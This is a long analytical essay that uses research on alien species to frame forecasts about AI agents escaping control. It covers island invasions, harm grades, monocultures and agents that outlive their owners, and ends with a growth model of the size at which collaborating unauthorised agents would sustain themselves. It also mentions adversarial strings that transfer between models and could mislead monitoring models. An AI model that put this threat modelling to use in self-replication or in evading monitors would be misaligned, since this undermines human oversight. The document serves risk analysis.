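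Cassey (2003), in *A comparative analysis of the relative success of introduced land birds*, also found a higher success rate on islands, but the difference was not consistent across bird families or parts of the world. Introductions succeeded more often within a biogeographic region (a large area with a shared evolutionary history) than between regions. This could make islands appear easier to invade, even if they are not, when a larger share of their introductions come from the same region. Suppose that, on islands and mainlands alike, 50% of introductions within a region succeed and 30% of those between regions do. If 60% of island introductions but only 30% of mainland ones come from the same region, the success rates will be 42% on islands and 36% on mainlands.

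*Remoteness promotes biological invasions on islands worldwide* (Moser, Lenzner and colleagues, 2018) compared 257 tropical and subtropical islands and island groups. Those farther from the mainland had fewer native species but more established alien species of plants, ants, reptiles and mammals. The number of established alien bird species showed no relationship with distance. The analysis accounted for each island's area, climate, range of elevation and income per person.

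These are counts of established species, so they measure the level of invasion. Moser and colleagues argue that invasibility explains the pattern, because remote islands import fewer goods and so probably receive fewer accidental arrivals. The argument is reasonable, but trade is an indirect measure of introductions, and reliable records of introductions exist only for birds, the only group that doesn't show the pattern. The study also compares near islands with distant ones, so it can't show how either differs from a continent.

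Some islands are also easier to invade than others. Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues studied introduced birds on 41 oceanic islands and archipelagos and found that introduction effort mattered most to whether the birds established. Birds were also more likely to fail where there were many species of predatory mammal. People probably brought most of those predators, since few land mammals reach oceanic islands unaided. Earlier invaders may therefore have made the islands harder to invade.

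### Harm on islands

Many island animals have no effective response to a new predator. *Knocking on Heaven's Door* defines this naivety as a failure to recognise a predator and defend against it because the two species have no shared evolutionary history. When rats first reach an island, a ground-nesting bird may do nothing as one approaches its eggs. The definition also covers mainland animals, and Australian predators that die from eating cane toads are naive in a similar way.

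According to IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*, 90% of documented global extinctions in which invasive alien species were a major cause happened on islands. Local extinctions, in which a species disappears from one place but may survive elsewhere, make up 9% of documented impacts on islands and 4% on mainlands. The difference appears much larger for global extinctions, partly because many island species live nowhere else, so losing a single population can mean losing the species. The 90% also depends on how severely invaders affect island populations and how many invasions islands have had, so it does not measure the chance that an invader on an island will cause an extinction.

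A more direct test compares the same kinds of animal on islands and mainlands. *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity* (Bescond-Michel, Bacher and Vimercati, 2025) collected 1,616 records of harm by introduced deer, goats, pigs and other large plant-eating mammals. It classed an impact as strong if it reduced or eliminated a native population, and weak if it affected only individuals. Strong impacts were significantly more likely on islands. The statistical model allowed for differences between the introduced species, so the result is unlikely to be explained by more harmful species having been introduced to islands.

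Strong benefits to native species were also more likely on islands. This suggests that island populations respond more to any large newcomer, which naivety alone would not explain. Small populations and short food chains may matter too.

The harm also depends on the kind of species introduced. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to drive native species extinct. In *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, four of twelve groups of mammals accounted for most of the variation in losses of threatened vertebrates from islands: rats, cats, pigs, and a group made up of mongooses and the weasel family. A rate of harm measured on islands with rats and cats would be far too high for a finch introduced to the same islands.

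### Disturbed land

Fire, ploughing, grazing and building can make room for alien species. Clearing a patch of forest, for example, removes the plants that would have shaded out seedlings and leaves water and nutrients unused. The disturbance hypothesis is that alien species therefore do better in highly disturbed ecosystems than in relatively undisturbed ones.

The mechanism is plausible, and roadsides and building sites are full of alien weeds. But vehicles, soil and garden waste also bring a lot of seed to these places. Because propagule pressure raises the chance of establishment, a roadside would look more easily invaded than a forest even if each seed were equally likely to establish in both.

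An experimenter could separate the two explanations by clearing some plots at random, leaving others alone and sowing the same number of seeds in each. Surveys of existing vegetation can't separate them unless someone also measures the seed supply. The broader evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than its popularity suggests. Jeschke and colleagues, who did not test it themselves, cite a 2012 study by Moles and colleagues that found only weak support for it in plant data.

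Disturbance may also contribute to the island results. *Effects of land-use change and related pressures on alien and native subsets* describes how human pressures and natural features, such as a small pool of native species, may combine to make island communities prone to invasion. If farms cover a larger share of an island than of the mainland it is compared with, farming causes part of the apparent island effect.

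Disturbance often opens a place to invasion only temporarily, so invasibility can change from year to year. Suppose a field is open to a certain weed in one year out of every ten, and a batch of seed has a 50% chance of establishing in the open year and a 2% chance in any other. A batch that arrives in a random year has about a 7% chance. If a batch arrives every year for ten years, one will arrive in the open year, and the chance that at least one establishes is about 58%. A single failed introduction is therefore poor evidence that a place can't be invaded.

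### Species-poor communities and monocultures

In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), the British ecologist Charles Elton argued that communities with few species are easier to invade. Biologists call this the biotic resistance hypothesis. A mixture of plants with deep and shallow roots, some growing early in the year and some late, leaves less water and light for a newcomer than a single species would. A mixture of many species is also more likely to include at least one that can outcompete the newcomer, in which case it matters more which species are present than how many.

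A monoculture, such as a field planted with a single crop, is also vulnerable to invaders that feed on the residents and so do not have to compete with them. An insect or fungus that can attack one plant can attack them all, and it finds its next host right beside the last.

Experiments on small plots generally support Elton. *The invasion paradox* (Fridley and colleagues, 2007) found that plots with more native species usually have fewer alien ones, while surveys of large areas usually find the opposite. *Biotic acceptance in introduced amphibians and reptiles in Europe and North America* (Ferreira, Stevenson and colleagues, 2012) likewise notes that most continental tests, typically of plants, have found more alien species where there are more native ones.

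The usual explanation is that fertile, varied regions with a mild climate suit many species of both kinds. Within a region, where conditions are similar, additional residents still make life harder for newcomers. Both patterns can appear in the same data, as in this invented case:

| Region | Plot | Native species | Alien species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and uniform | Poorer | 4 | 3 |
| Dry and uniform | Richer | 8 | 1 |
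| Fertile and varied | Poorer | 14 | 8 |
| Fertile and varied | Richer | 18 | 6 |

Within each region, the plot with four more native species has two fewer alien species. But the fertile region averages ten more native species and five more alien species than the dry one. Diversity would therefore appear to attract invaders in a survey of regional averages, but to keep them out in an experiment within either region.

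Jeschke and colleagues found that only 29% of 129 tests supported biotic resistance. Of these, 57 compared the number of native species with the number of alien species, which measures the level of invasion. Only 14 compared native diversity with the share of introduced species that established, which is much closer to measuring invasibility. The 29% figure therefore shows that diversity poorly predicts how invaded a place is, but it is weaker evidence against Elton's mechanism.

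The effect is also limited where it exists. Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *A meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, concluded that competitors and plant-eating animals rarely keep alien plants out altogether, but they limit how abundant the plants become. Jeschke and colleagues warn against treating diverse ecosystems as inherently safe.

### Monocultures in computing

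The comparison with monocultures is well known in computer security. *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (Geer et al., 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous because most of the world's computers ran the same operating system. Computers with the same code have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one can work on nearly all of them.

Sharing code makes it more likely that every computer is lost at once, but it doesn't necessarily raise the average loss. Suppose an operating system has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that lets an attacker take over every computer running it. The expected loss is 10% of computers a year, whether everyone uses one system or ten systems with independent flaws have equal shares of the market. But the chance of losing every computer in the same year is 1 in 10 with one system and 1 in 10 billion with ten.

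Diversity can reduce the average loss too if the attack spreads from machine to machine. Say each infected computer contacts c others at random before someone cleans it, and a share f of all computers is vulnerable. Each infection then causes about

R = c × f

new ones in the early stages. If c is 20 and f is 90%, R is 18 and the infection grows explosively. If f is 4%, R is 0.8 and the infection dies out.

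However, diversity helps an intruder that needs to get into only one system. If each system has a 10% chance of being open in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten independent systems is open is 65%. A varied network could therefore make it easier for an AI agent to keep a copy of itself running somewhere, but harder for it to spread widely.

Later work extends the argument to services that rely on the same few AI models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data tend to fail the same people, so someone wrongly rejected by one employer's software may be rejected by others' too. Weaknesses can also carry over between different models. Zou, Wang and colleagues devised strings of text that overrode the safety training of openly available models, and the same strings often worked on commercial models whose inner workings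 they couldn't see (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023). If a company uses one model to do its work and a similar one to check for misuse, text that misleads the first may also mislead the second.

### What digital systems lack

Of the three features, monoculture applies best to AI. Disturbance has a looser counterpart in the months when an organisation replaces its software or gives agents new permissions, which can leave old accounts open and computers unmonitored. But ecological disturbance also helps invaders by removing competitors, and this half of the mechanism has no obvious equivalent, because an intruder seldom has to displace existing programs to run.

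The island comparison is the weakest. Naive island animals lost their ancestors' defences over a long isolation, or never had any against the newcomer, and inherited defences take generations to evolve. Digital systems may be similarly unprepared for AI agents, since people designed them for human users, but computer networks have not been isolated in a comparable way and have faced hostile programs for decades. Engineers can also design a defence and send it to millions of machines within days. A monoculture helps them here, since one patch can repair every copy of the shared code.

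Still, a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that the worm, a self-copying program, infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes in January 2003, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Fast updates are also risky, because they reach so many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

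Misaligned AI may spread faster through systems that share code than through varied ones, but the harm may not last as long as it does on an island, because the systems can be repaired quickly. The share of extinctions that occurred on islands is a particularly poor guide to harm from AI, since it depends on prey that had no experience of such predators and on species that live nowhere else.

Even among species, a rate measured in one kind of place needs adjusting before it is applied to another. Several of the best records come from islands, including those of Hawaii's garden plants and Taiwan's cage birds, while the 50% establishment rate that Jeschke and Strayer found for vertebrates comes from two continents. A forecaster who knew how much a difference in place changes the odds of establishment could multiply the borrowed odds by that factor. Nobody has measured that factor for the step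 from ecosystems to computer networks, so the forecast needs a wider range instead. If the borrowed rate is 25% and the new setting could make the odds up to three times lower or higher, the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

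## How severe the harm is, and how often it is severe

Many published rates of harm from alien species make no distinction between a plant that slightly slows its neighbours' growth and a snake that wipes out an island's birds. The last category in the tens rule is "pest", which can mean anything from a nuisance in flower beds to the cause of a species' loss. To find out how often established species do great damage, researchers need a scale of damage and a count of the species at each point on it.

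### How biologists grade the damage

EICAT, the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa, is a five-step scale for the harm an alien species does to native ones. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which also runs the Red List of threatened species, adopted it as a standard in 2020. IUCN separates the grades by whether the alien affects individuals, reduces a population or removes a native species altogether:

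| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Minimal Concern | Researchers have looked for an effect on native individuals and found none |
| Minor | Native individuals grow, breed or defend themselves less well, but no population declines |
| Moderate | At least one native population declines, but none dies out locally |
| Major | At least one native species dies out locally, but would return if the alien went |
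| Massive | At least one native species dies out locally and would not return, or dies out everywhere |

A population counts as declining only when it has fewer mature individuals. If rats ate most of the eggs of a seabird that lives for 40 years, the damage would be rated below Moderate until the number of adults fell, which could take decades. But predators can never be rated Minimal Concern, because eating native animals counts as at least a Minor impact.

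Major and Massive differ only in whether the loss is reversible. The loss counts as reversible if the native species would probably return without new human help within ten years or three generations of the alien's disappearance, whichever is longer. The grade therefore depends on geography as well as the alien. A predator that wipes out a bird species in one wood among many has a Major impact, because birds from the other woods can move back in. If it wipes out the same species on a remote island, the impact is Massive.

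Assessors consider twelve ways a species can do harm, including competition, predation, disease and interbreeding, and grade it by its worst recorded impact anywhere outside its native range. Wilson, Daehler and colleagues (2020), in *Frameworks used in Invasion Science*, explain that an earlier system added up scores for different kinds of impact, and that the sums did not always make logical sense. *A Unified Classification of Alien Species Based on the Magnitude*, the 2014 proposal that became EICAT, replaced the sum with the maximum.

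Assessors class a species as Data Deficient if nobody has studied its impact well enough to grade it. They grade a species as Minimal Concern only if somebody has looked for an effect and not found one. IUCN has no grade for "no impact" because it assumes that every alien species has some effect on its new surroundings.

The rose-ringed parakeet is a simple case. It has wild populations outside its native range and its effects are well documented, so it is not Data Deficient. Studies in Belgium found that it competes with the Eurasian nuthatch for nest sites and reduces nuthatch numbers, which makes its impact at least Moderate. There is no evidence that nuthatches have died out anywhere as a result, so its impact is not Major. Assessors graded the parakeet Moderate, with high confidence because several peer-reviewed studies agree.

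The brown tree snake is graded Massive by the same tests, because the flycatcher it wiped out on Guam lived nowhere else. A species can also receive this top grade without killing anything. The mallard is graded Massive because it interbreeds with other ducks, and under IUCN's criteria a native population is lost once no pure members remain.

The grades are coarse. Moderate includes any decline short of local extinction, so the parakeet's effect on nuthatches gets the same grade as the loss of over 90% of yellow-spotted monitors where cane toads have arrived. They also measure only harm to native species. A parallel scale, SEICAT, grades harm to people by how much it changes their activities, from making an activity such as fishing or farming harder to ending it permanently in a place. Evans, Blackburn and colleagues (2020) used it in *Application of the Socio-Economic Impact Classification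 for Alien Taxa (SEICAT)* for the first worldwide assessment of how alien birds affect human well-being.

### Birds and weed control agents, grade by grade

Evans, Kumschick and Blackburn assessed all 415 bird species with alien populations, which was the first use of EICAT on a whole class of animals, according to the South African research centre C·I·B (2016). In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza graded the damage that 512 biocontrol agents, the insects and other organisms that people release against weeds, had done to plants other than their targets. They used a five-step scale similar but not identical to EICAT.

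| Worst recorded impact | Alien birds | Weed control agents |
|---|---|---|
| No usable evidence (birds) or none recorded (agents) | 296 (71%) | 469 (91.6%) |
| Minimal or Minor | 82 (20%) | 39 (7.6%) |
| Moderate or Major | 32 (8%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| Massive | 5 (1.2%) | 1 (0.2%) |

IUCN calls a species "harmful" if its grade is Moderate or above. By that standard, 37 of the birds (9%) are harmful, and 5 of those have done irreversible damage. The rate of serious harm among the weed control agents is 0.8%, about a tenth of the birds' rate.

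Part of that gap arises because the birds all have alien populations, while the 512 agents include some that never established. But about 71% of weed agents have established somewhere, so excluding the failures would raise the 0.8% figure only to about 1.1%. Most of the difference probably comes from diet. People choose weed agents because they eat one kind of plant, but nobody chose the birds for such limited effects.

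The figures for agents also depend on how hard people have looked. Suckling and Sforza cite a count from 2000 in which 12 agents, about 3% of those released, had attacked plants other than their targets. By 2012 the count was 43 agents, or 8.4%. Some of the increase comes from newer releases and some from insects released earlier that botanists had not watched closely. Suckling and Sforza accept that they may have missed minor damage, but argue that somebody would probably have noticed a plant population collapsing. That argument is reasonable for a common roadside thistle in Nebraska but weaker for a rare plant in a country with few botanists.

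### The worldwide totals

Roy and colleagues report documented harm from 3,500 of the world's 37,000 established alien species, or 9.5%. *An assessment of the environmental and socio-economic impacts of alien rabbits* cites European Commission figures that about 15% of Europe's roughly 12,000 alien species do harm. The European share may be higher because biologists have studied Europe's species more closely.

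The worldwide 9.5% and the 9% for birds are both close to the 10% of the "impact tens rule", but the agreement is weaker than it looks because the two figures use different thresholds for harm. The 3,500 species include any with a documented negative impact, while each of the 37 bird species has reduced a native population.

*Global impacts dataset of invasive alien species (GIDIAS)* (2025) makes public the evidence behind the worldwide total of 3,500. It holds more than 22,000 records of negative, positive and neutral impacts for 3,353 species, taken from over 6,700 sources, and its compilers tried to link each record to a grade in EICAT or SEICAT. Researchers can use it to compare kinds of harm across plants, animals and microbes, but they cannot calculate a rate of harm from it alone, because it leaves out species without a recorded impact. Its total of 3,353 does not independently confirm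 the 3,500, since both come from the IPBES assessment.

Under EICAT, a change to soil or water counts only if it harms native species. *Expanding invasive species impact assessments to the ecosystem level with EEICAT* proposes an extension of the scale that would count such a change as a Minor impact even if nobody has detected any effect on living things. More species would then have a recorded impact, even though their actual effects would be the same.

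Roy and colleagues also report that invasive alien species have contributed to 60% of known extinctions. This figure is little help in estimating how likely an alien species is to cause an extinction, because that also depends on how many different invaders were involved. If 600 of 1,000 recorded extinctions involved aliens, and a single invader had contributed to all 600, the chance that an established alien species contributes to an extinction would be 1 in 37,000. If 600 different invaders had contributed to one each, it would be 1 in 62. The invaders were also often only one of several causes, because many of these native species were losing habitat or being hunted.

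Invasive species cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019, a figure Roy and colleagues call very conservative. They also report that the cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970, but a good part of that increase probably reflects better accounting rather than more damage. Fourfold growth per decade implies a worldwide cost of less than $500 million in 1970, when most continents already had alien rats, crop pests and weeds. The 2019 total does not depend on that trend.

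### A few species do most of the worst harm

In both counts, a few species did all of the most severe damage. Five of the 415 bird species did all the damage graded Massive. Among the 512 biological control agents used against weeds, four insects did all the damage graded Moderate or above, and one of them, the cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum*, accounts for most of it. Alien mammals on islands follow the same pattern, with rats and cats among the worst.

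People released the cactus moth in the Caribbean in the 1950s to control prickly pears, including native ones that farmers regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, by accident or on its own, and now threatens a native cactus there with extinction. Only two of the four insects did their damage where people deliberately released them, and a count of harm at the release sites alone would have missed the worst case.

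The birds also give some idea of which species do the most severe harm. When the worst impact was predation, it was Moderate or above in 15 of 26 gradings, compared with 14 of 63 for competition. A species that does equal harm in two ways has two gradings. Parrots mostly compete for nest holes, and only 2 of their 32 gradings were Moderate or above, compared with 21 of 48 for perching birds. Someone who knows how an introduced bird interacts with other species can therefore predict the severity of its harm better than by using the average for all birds.

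When harm is this concentrated, almost no species causes an average amount of it. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 established alien species, 90 cost $1 million a year each, 4 cost $1 billion each and the rest cost nothing. The average is about $4 million a year, although no species costs close to that, and the worst four account for 98% of the total. Small samples are also likely to mislead. A biologist who picked 100 of these species at random would have about a two-in-three chance of missing all four, and would then almost always estimate the average at less than $200,000.

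### Species that nobody has studied

The 9% rate for birds is right if all 296 species without usable evidence are harmless. If they instead resemble the 119 species that assessors could grade, the rate is 31%. Neither assumption is likely to be true.

Biologists tend to study species that cause harm. The assessors found an average of 1.3 empirical sources for each bird with a Moderate or worse impact and 0.4 for each bird with a lower grade. Almost three-quarters of all the sources were anecdotal. Many unstudied birds have probably escaped attention because they do little. But evidence is also scarcer for birds that arrived recently or live in a small area. This scarcity reflects their limited opportunities to do harm, and people's limited opportunities to notice it, more than the harm they will eventually do.

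If the unstudied birds are a third as likely to be harmful as the studied ones, the overall rate is about 16%. The one-third is a guess, but a modest amount of undetected harm would nearly double the published rate.

The worldwide figure has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because birds are among the best-studied animals. Simberloff, Bortolus and colleagues (2024) state in *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science* that most alien species in every major habitat have never had their impacts assessed, and that a vast number in the oceans go unreported. If biologists have properly assessed only half of the 37,000 established species, the rate of harm among those they assessed is 19% instead of 9.5%.

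### The worst case and the typical case

Grading by the worst recorded impact has the opposite effect. Suppose an alien rat has a 5% chance of wiping out a native species on each island it reaches. If biologists study it on 20 islands, there is a 64% chance that they record at least one local extinction. The rat is then graded Major or Massive everywhere, even if it caused no extinctions on the other 19 islands. A similar rat that had reached only one island would very probably have a lower grade.

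The grade therefore shows whether a species has ever caused harm of a given severity, and a species that has lived in many places has had more chances to do so. Estimating the probability that the next introduction will cause a local extinction requires the share of past introductions that did so, which could be far smaller than the grade suggests. IUCN warns that EICAT is not a risk assessment.

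Under guidelines from IUCN (2020), a species keeps the grade for its maximum recorded impact even after people have eradicated every alien population. Assessors lower the grade only if the earlier evidence turns out to be wrong, for instance because something else had caused the decline. When the main cause is unclear, they assume it was the alien species. This is a sensible precaution for a conservation agency, but it means assessors will sometimes attribute damage from ploughing or drought to an alien species, which inflates the count of severe cases.

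A worst-case rule also makes the result depend on how thoroughly assessors search, because one overlooked paper can change a grade. *How repeatable is the Environmental Impact Classification of Alien Taxa (EICAT)?* compares two independent worldwide assessments of alien amphibians. Both started with the same list of pre-2007 literature. For later work, one assessor searched general phrases such as "invasive species" with "frog", while the other team searched for each species by its scientific name. A study of one toad species that never used the word "invasive" might turn up only in the second search.

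### Do biologists overstate the harm?

Some critics think the whole field is biased towards finding harm. Pereyra and colleagues (2024) read the introductions of 300 papers on the effects of alien species and classed 66% as framing the species negatively, 33% as neutral and 1% as positive. They concluded that bias casts doubt on the field's findings and suggested that it stifles other views.

Simberloff and colleagues wrote the reply. They object that two or three people judged each paper's framing, and from its introduction alone, where scientists explain why a topic matters and so tend to mention damage. They also point to the IPBES assessment, in which 85% of documented impacts were negative. Biologists used to think that very few aliens were a problem, they argue, and changed their minds as evidence accumulated:

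- Researchers have now studied many more species in detail.
- Some effects are hard to see, such as a plant that fertilises the soil and so alters which other plants can grow there.
- Some species stay rare for decades and then spread suddenly.
- Some species that everyone took for natives turn out to be aliens, like the smooth cordgrass along the Atlantic coast of South America.

Simberloff and colleagues are right that the tone of a paper's introduction is poor evidence that its results are false. But the 85% is inconclusive because it is a share of the impacts that researchers chose to study and report. If they mostly look for damage, most of the impacts they report will be harmful, even if every finding is correct. The bird assessment shows that researchers do study harmful species disproportionately.

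In their reply, Simberloff and colleagues also say that the fraction of alien species that do harm far exceeds 1%, and give 50% for vertebrates as an example, citing Jeschke and Pyšek. But that 50% is the average share of vertebrates that pass each step up to spread, not the share that do harm. Their broader claim still holds without that figure. If about half of introduced birds establish and 9% of those are harmful in IUCN's sense, then between 4 and 5% of introduced birds are harmful.

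The two sides also disagree about extinctions. Pereyra and colleagues say that no alien plant is known to have caused one. Simberloff and colleagues answer that the study behind this claim covered only native plants, not animals, and found many native plants reduced so far that their survival is in doubt. Both statements can be true, because plants die out slowly and a species down to a few old individuals counts as surviving until the last one dies.

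Vimercati, Probert and colleagues (2022) note in *The EICAT+ framework enables classification of positive impacts of alien taxa* that most methods for assessing alien species have no way to record an increase in native wildlife. They propose a scale of benefits to match the scale of harm, running from better growth in native individuals to the return of a species that had died out locally. One alien species can have a high grade on both scales, for example by sheltering one native bird and starving another. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* has since used both scales for one oceanic island. Benefits cannot simply be subtracted from harms, because a gain for a common species does not restore a lost one, but a record of harm alone overstates how bad the average alien species is.

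Simberloff and colleagues defend treating every alien species as potentially harmful by comparing them with actinic keratoses, rough patches of skin that occasionally turn into cancer. By one estimate, only 0.6% become cancerous each year, yet most doctors treat them at once. The comparison supports acting on a low probability when the outcome is severe and treatment is cheap, but it gives no reason to think the probability is high.

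### From establishment to extinction

The bird data give a series of conditional rates. Those in the right-hand column are calculated as if the unstudied species were just like the studied ones, so they are close to an upper limit for the kinds of harm already on record.

| Rung | Species on record | Share of the rung above | Share of all 415 | Share if unstudied birds match the studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
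| Alien population in the wild | 415 | | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful (Moderate or above) | 37 | 9% | 9% | 31% |
| Irreversible local extinction (Massive) | 5 | 14% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Global extinction | at most 5 | at most 100% | at most 1.2% | at most 4% |

The last row gives only an upper limit on global extinctions. All of them are graded Massive, but an impact can also be Massive when the native species survives elsewhere. The third row omits local extinctions that could be reversed, because they are graded Major.

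A rougher estimate covers all alien species. Of the 119 alien bird species with usable evidence, five (4%) had caused an irreversible local extinction. If the same share holds for the 3,500 alien species with documented harm, about 150 of them have done so, or 0.4% of the 37,000 established species. Out of every 10,000 established alien species, then, about 950 have documented harm, about 40 have caused an irreversible local extinction of a native species, and fewer than 40 have contributed to a global extinction.

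The figure of 40 could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Mammals and snakes that prey on island animals are probably more harmful than birds, while plants, which make up a large part of the 37,000, may be less harmful. Still, the gap between the levels of severity is large enough to remain despite errors of that size. On these numbers, species with documented harm are more than twenty times as common as species that have caused an irreversible local extinction, so anyone who uses this record to estimate a rate of harm, for AI or for anything else, has to decide first which outcome they mean.

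## What establishment and spread would mean for AI agents

Rates of introduction, establishment and spread for species can inform a forecast about AI only if each term has a definite meaning for software. Without criteria that an observer could check, one person could count every popular chatbot as established and another could count none.

### A counterpart for each step

| Step | Alien species | AI agent |
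|---|---|---|
| Import | People carry it to a new region | A developer builds it and runs it in closed tests |
| Introduction, broad sense | It lives in a garden, a field or a cage | Its developer or customers run it outside closed tests, under their control |
| Introduction, strict sense | It reaches the wild | It runs or acts where nobody entitled to permit this has done so |
| Establishment | Its population sustains itself without further arrivals or human care | Unauthorised running systems gain members faster than they lose them, without human upkeep |
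| Spread | The population expands well beyond the place of introduction | The population lasts in the networks of many separate organisations |
| Harm | It damages native species, or people's health and livelihoods | It damages people, property or institutions |

Most AI products are introduced only in the broad sense. A rate for all released AI products is therefore more comparable to the 5% naturalisation rate for Hawaii's ornamental plants, which is measured from cultivation, than to the 50% establishment rate for birds, which is measured from introduction to the wild.

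Distance is a good measure of how far toads have spread but a poor one for software, because agents in one company's data centres may be on four continents and still depend on that company's decisions. The number of separately run networks in which the population persists is a more useful measure, since each network has its own staff to find and remove the agents. By this measure, spread has begun once no single organisation could end the population by clearing its own machines.

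Agents on one organisation's computers could reach a second organisation's within hours and be gone from both a week later, so the number of networks they have reached is not evidence of spread.

### Four hard cases

A popular AI assistant is cultivated like a crop, however many customers it has. It may run as millions of copies at once, but that is evidence only that people want it. Wheat is an alien species in North America and covers vast areas there because farmers sow it every year. Similarly, the company that owns the assistant pays for the computers, and the copies stop when the company stops running them.

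A model with published weights is different because its developer can't recall it. Thousands of people may keep copies of the files, but a stored file does nothing until somebody runs it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical model of AI populations, counts only active systems, so downloads that nobody runs don't add to its total. Each copy that does run usually has a user who started it and pays for the electricity, so it is still like a cultivated plant. But publishing the weights increases the number of places from which an agent could escape, and it gives any unauthorised population a model that nobody can withdraw.

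Some of those users may be criminals who run copies on other people's computers. Those copies are unauthorised, but they are not established as long as the criminals have to keep replacing them.

An agent that outlives its owner is harder to classify. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about a fictional technical standard from 2035, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that run on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain. Such an agent earns money by trading or selling services and spends it on the computing that keeps it running. If its income covers its costs, it keeps running after its owner dies. If the money runs out, it stops, but anyone who later pays into its account can revive it. Part of this already exists in Spore.fun, which Hu and Fangting cite. It began in 2024, and its agents hold their own funds and produce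 successors. A study of those agents recorded both survival and extinction.

Hu and Fangting call an ownerless agent "feral". They note that feral animals in biology form self-sustaining populations, and that one ownerless agent is not a population. It is like an apple tree beside a ruined cottage, which may bear fruit for decades without leaving a seedling. Ownerless agents would establish only if they started successors faster than they went out of business.

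House mice eat grain that people grow and live in buildings that people heat, yet biologists count them as established because nobody is trying to keep them alive. By the same reasoning, the customers who pay an agent and the data centre that rents it a computer are part of its habitat, whereas an engineer who restarts it after every failure is providing upkeep.

The last case is a set of agents that gains computers without permission. Suppose 20 agents get access to 100 computers but start no new agents on them. The population is still 20, because computers don't count as members. If the agents then start 30 new ones there, the population is 50, and this is an introduction in the strict sense. If the computers' owners find and remove 45 of the 50 agents within a week, and the remaining five start no others, the introduction has failed.

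### The criterion

A population of AI agents is established if, without human upkeep, new unauthorised systems start running faster than existing ones stop. A system is unauthorised if nobody entitled to run it is choosing to keep it running, such as one on a stolen computer or one left running after its owner died. Upkeep means deliberate care, including launching replacements.

To count as established, a small population of AI agents would have to gain members faster than it lost them. This test would not apply to a population that had run out of computers, which would only replace its losses, as an established species does once it has filled its habitat. The growth would also have to last for many times the average life of one agent. If agents survived for two days on average, a weekend of growth would be weak evidence of establishment, but three months would be convincing.

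The criterion does not depend on the agents' goals. A population could meet it while carrying out an instruction that somebody gave once and forgot, and a badly misaligned agent would not meet it if it never started a second copy.

### Growth with and without collaboration

Crawley and Tanaka express almost the same criterion as an equation. A member of their population, which they call a unit, is an active AI system that can help to add more. In the simplest version, each unit makes its own attempts to add others, and the population changes as

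τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here N is the number of units, τ is the average time an attempt takes and q is the chance that it succeeds. A success adds κ units on average, and the population loses a share μ of its existing units during τ. The population grows if κq is greater than μ, that is, if q exceeds μ/κ.

Suppose that a success adds one unit on average and that 20% of units disappear in each interval. The population then grows only if q exceeds 20%. Over 50 intervals, a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 80 if q is 15% and grows to about 12,000 if q is 25%. The starting number doesn't affect whether the population grows or shrinks, because doubling the population doubles both gains and losses.

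That changes if the units collaborate. In the second version, all N units work on one shared attempt, and a success adds κ units for each unit already present:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The chance of success, p(N), now depends on the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, and derive p(N) in three steps:

1. Searching one level deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail.
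2. Each extra level multiplies the work by a constant factor, so depth grows only with the logarithm of the work.
3. The units divide the search between them, so the work they can do is proportional to N.

Together these give

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate in a test with N_ref units. The exponent β, which they call the collaboration gain, measures how quickly failures become rarer as the population grows. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

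The population breaks even when p(N) equals p_crit, which is μ/κ. Solving for N gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds a 10% success rate, while the break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. The ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raised to the power 1/0.035, which is about 28.6, it comes to roughly 28.9, and 16 times that is about 463. With one unit added per existing unit after each success, and losses of 20%, the population behaves like this:

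| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 32 | 12.2% | −7.8% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −5.7% |
| 128 | 16.3% | −3.7% |
| 256 | 18.3% | −1.7% |
| 512 | 20.3% | +0.3% |

The agents are equally capable in every row. Each doubling of their number adds only about two percentage points to the chance of success, so a laboratory that stopped at 16 agents would see a shrinking population and little sign of a threshold. The threshold is a strong Allee effect, which also occurs in some small animal populations.

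A population that starts below the threshold shrinks on average, so it can't be expected to reach 463 agents through its own growth. Somebody has to launch that many, or the group has to recruit agents that are already running. Developers do launch large groups. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem in 2026, whereas its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

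### How far the threshold can move

The figure of 463 comes from illustrative inputs, and modest changes to those inputs alter it substantially. The first four rows below come from Crawley and Tanaka, and the others follow from their formula.

| Change to the example | Population grows |
|---|---|
| None | above about 463 |
| Work rises more slowly than the number of agents | above about 1,700 |
| Joint work levels off in large groups | above about 550 |
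| Agents get in one another's way in large groups | between about 760 and 2,600 |
| β is 0.025 | above about 1,800 |
| β is 0.069 | above about 90 |
| Losses are 25% per interval instead of 20% | above about 2,900 |

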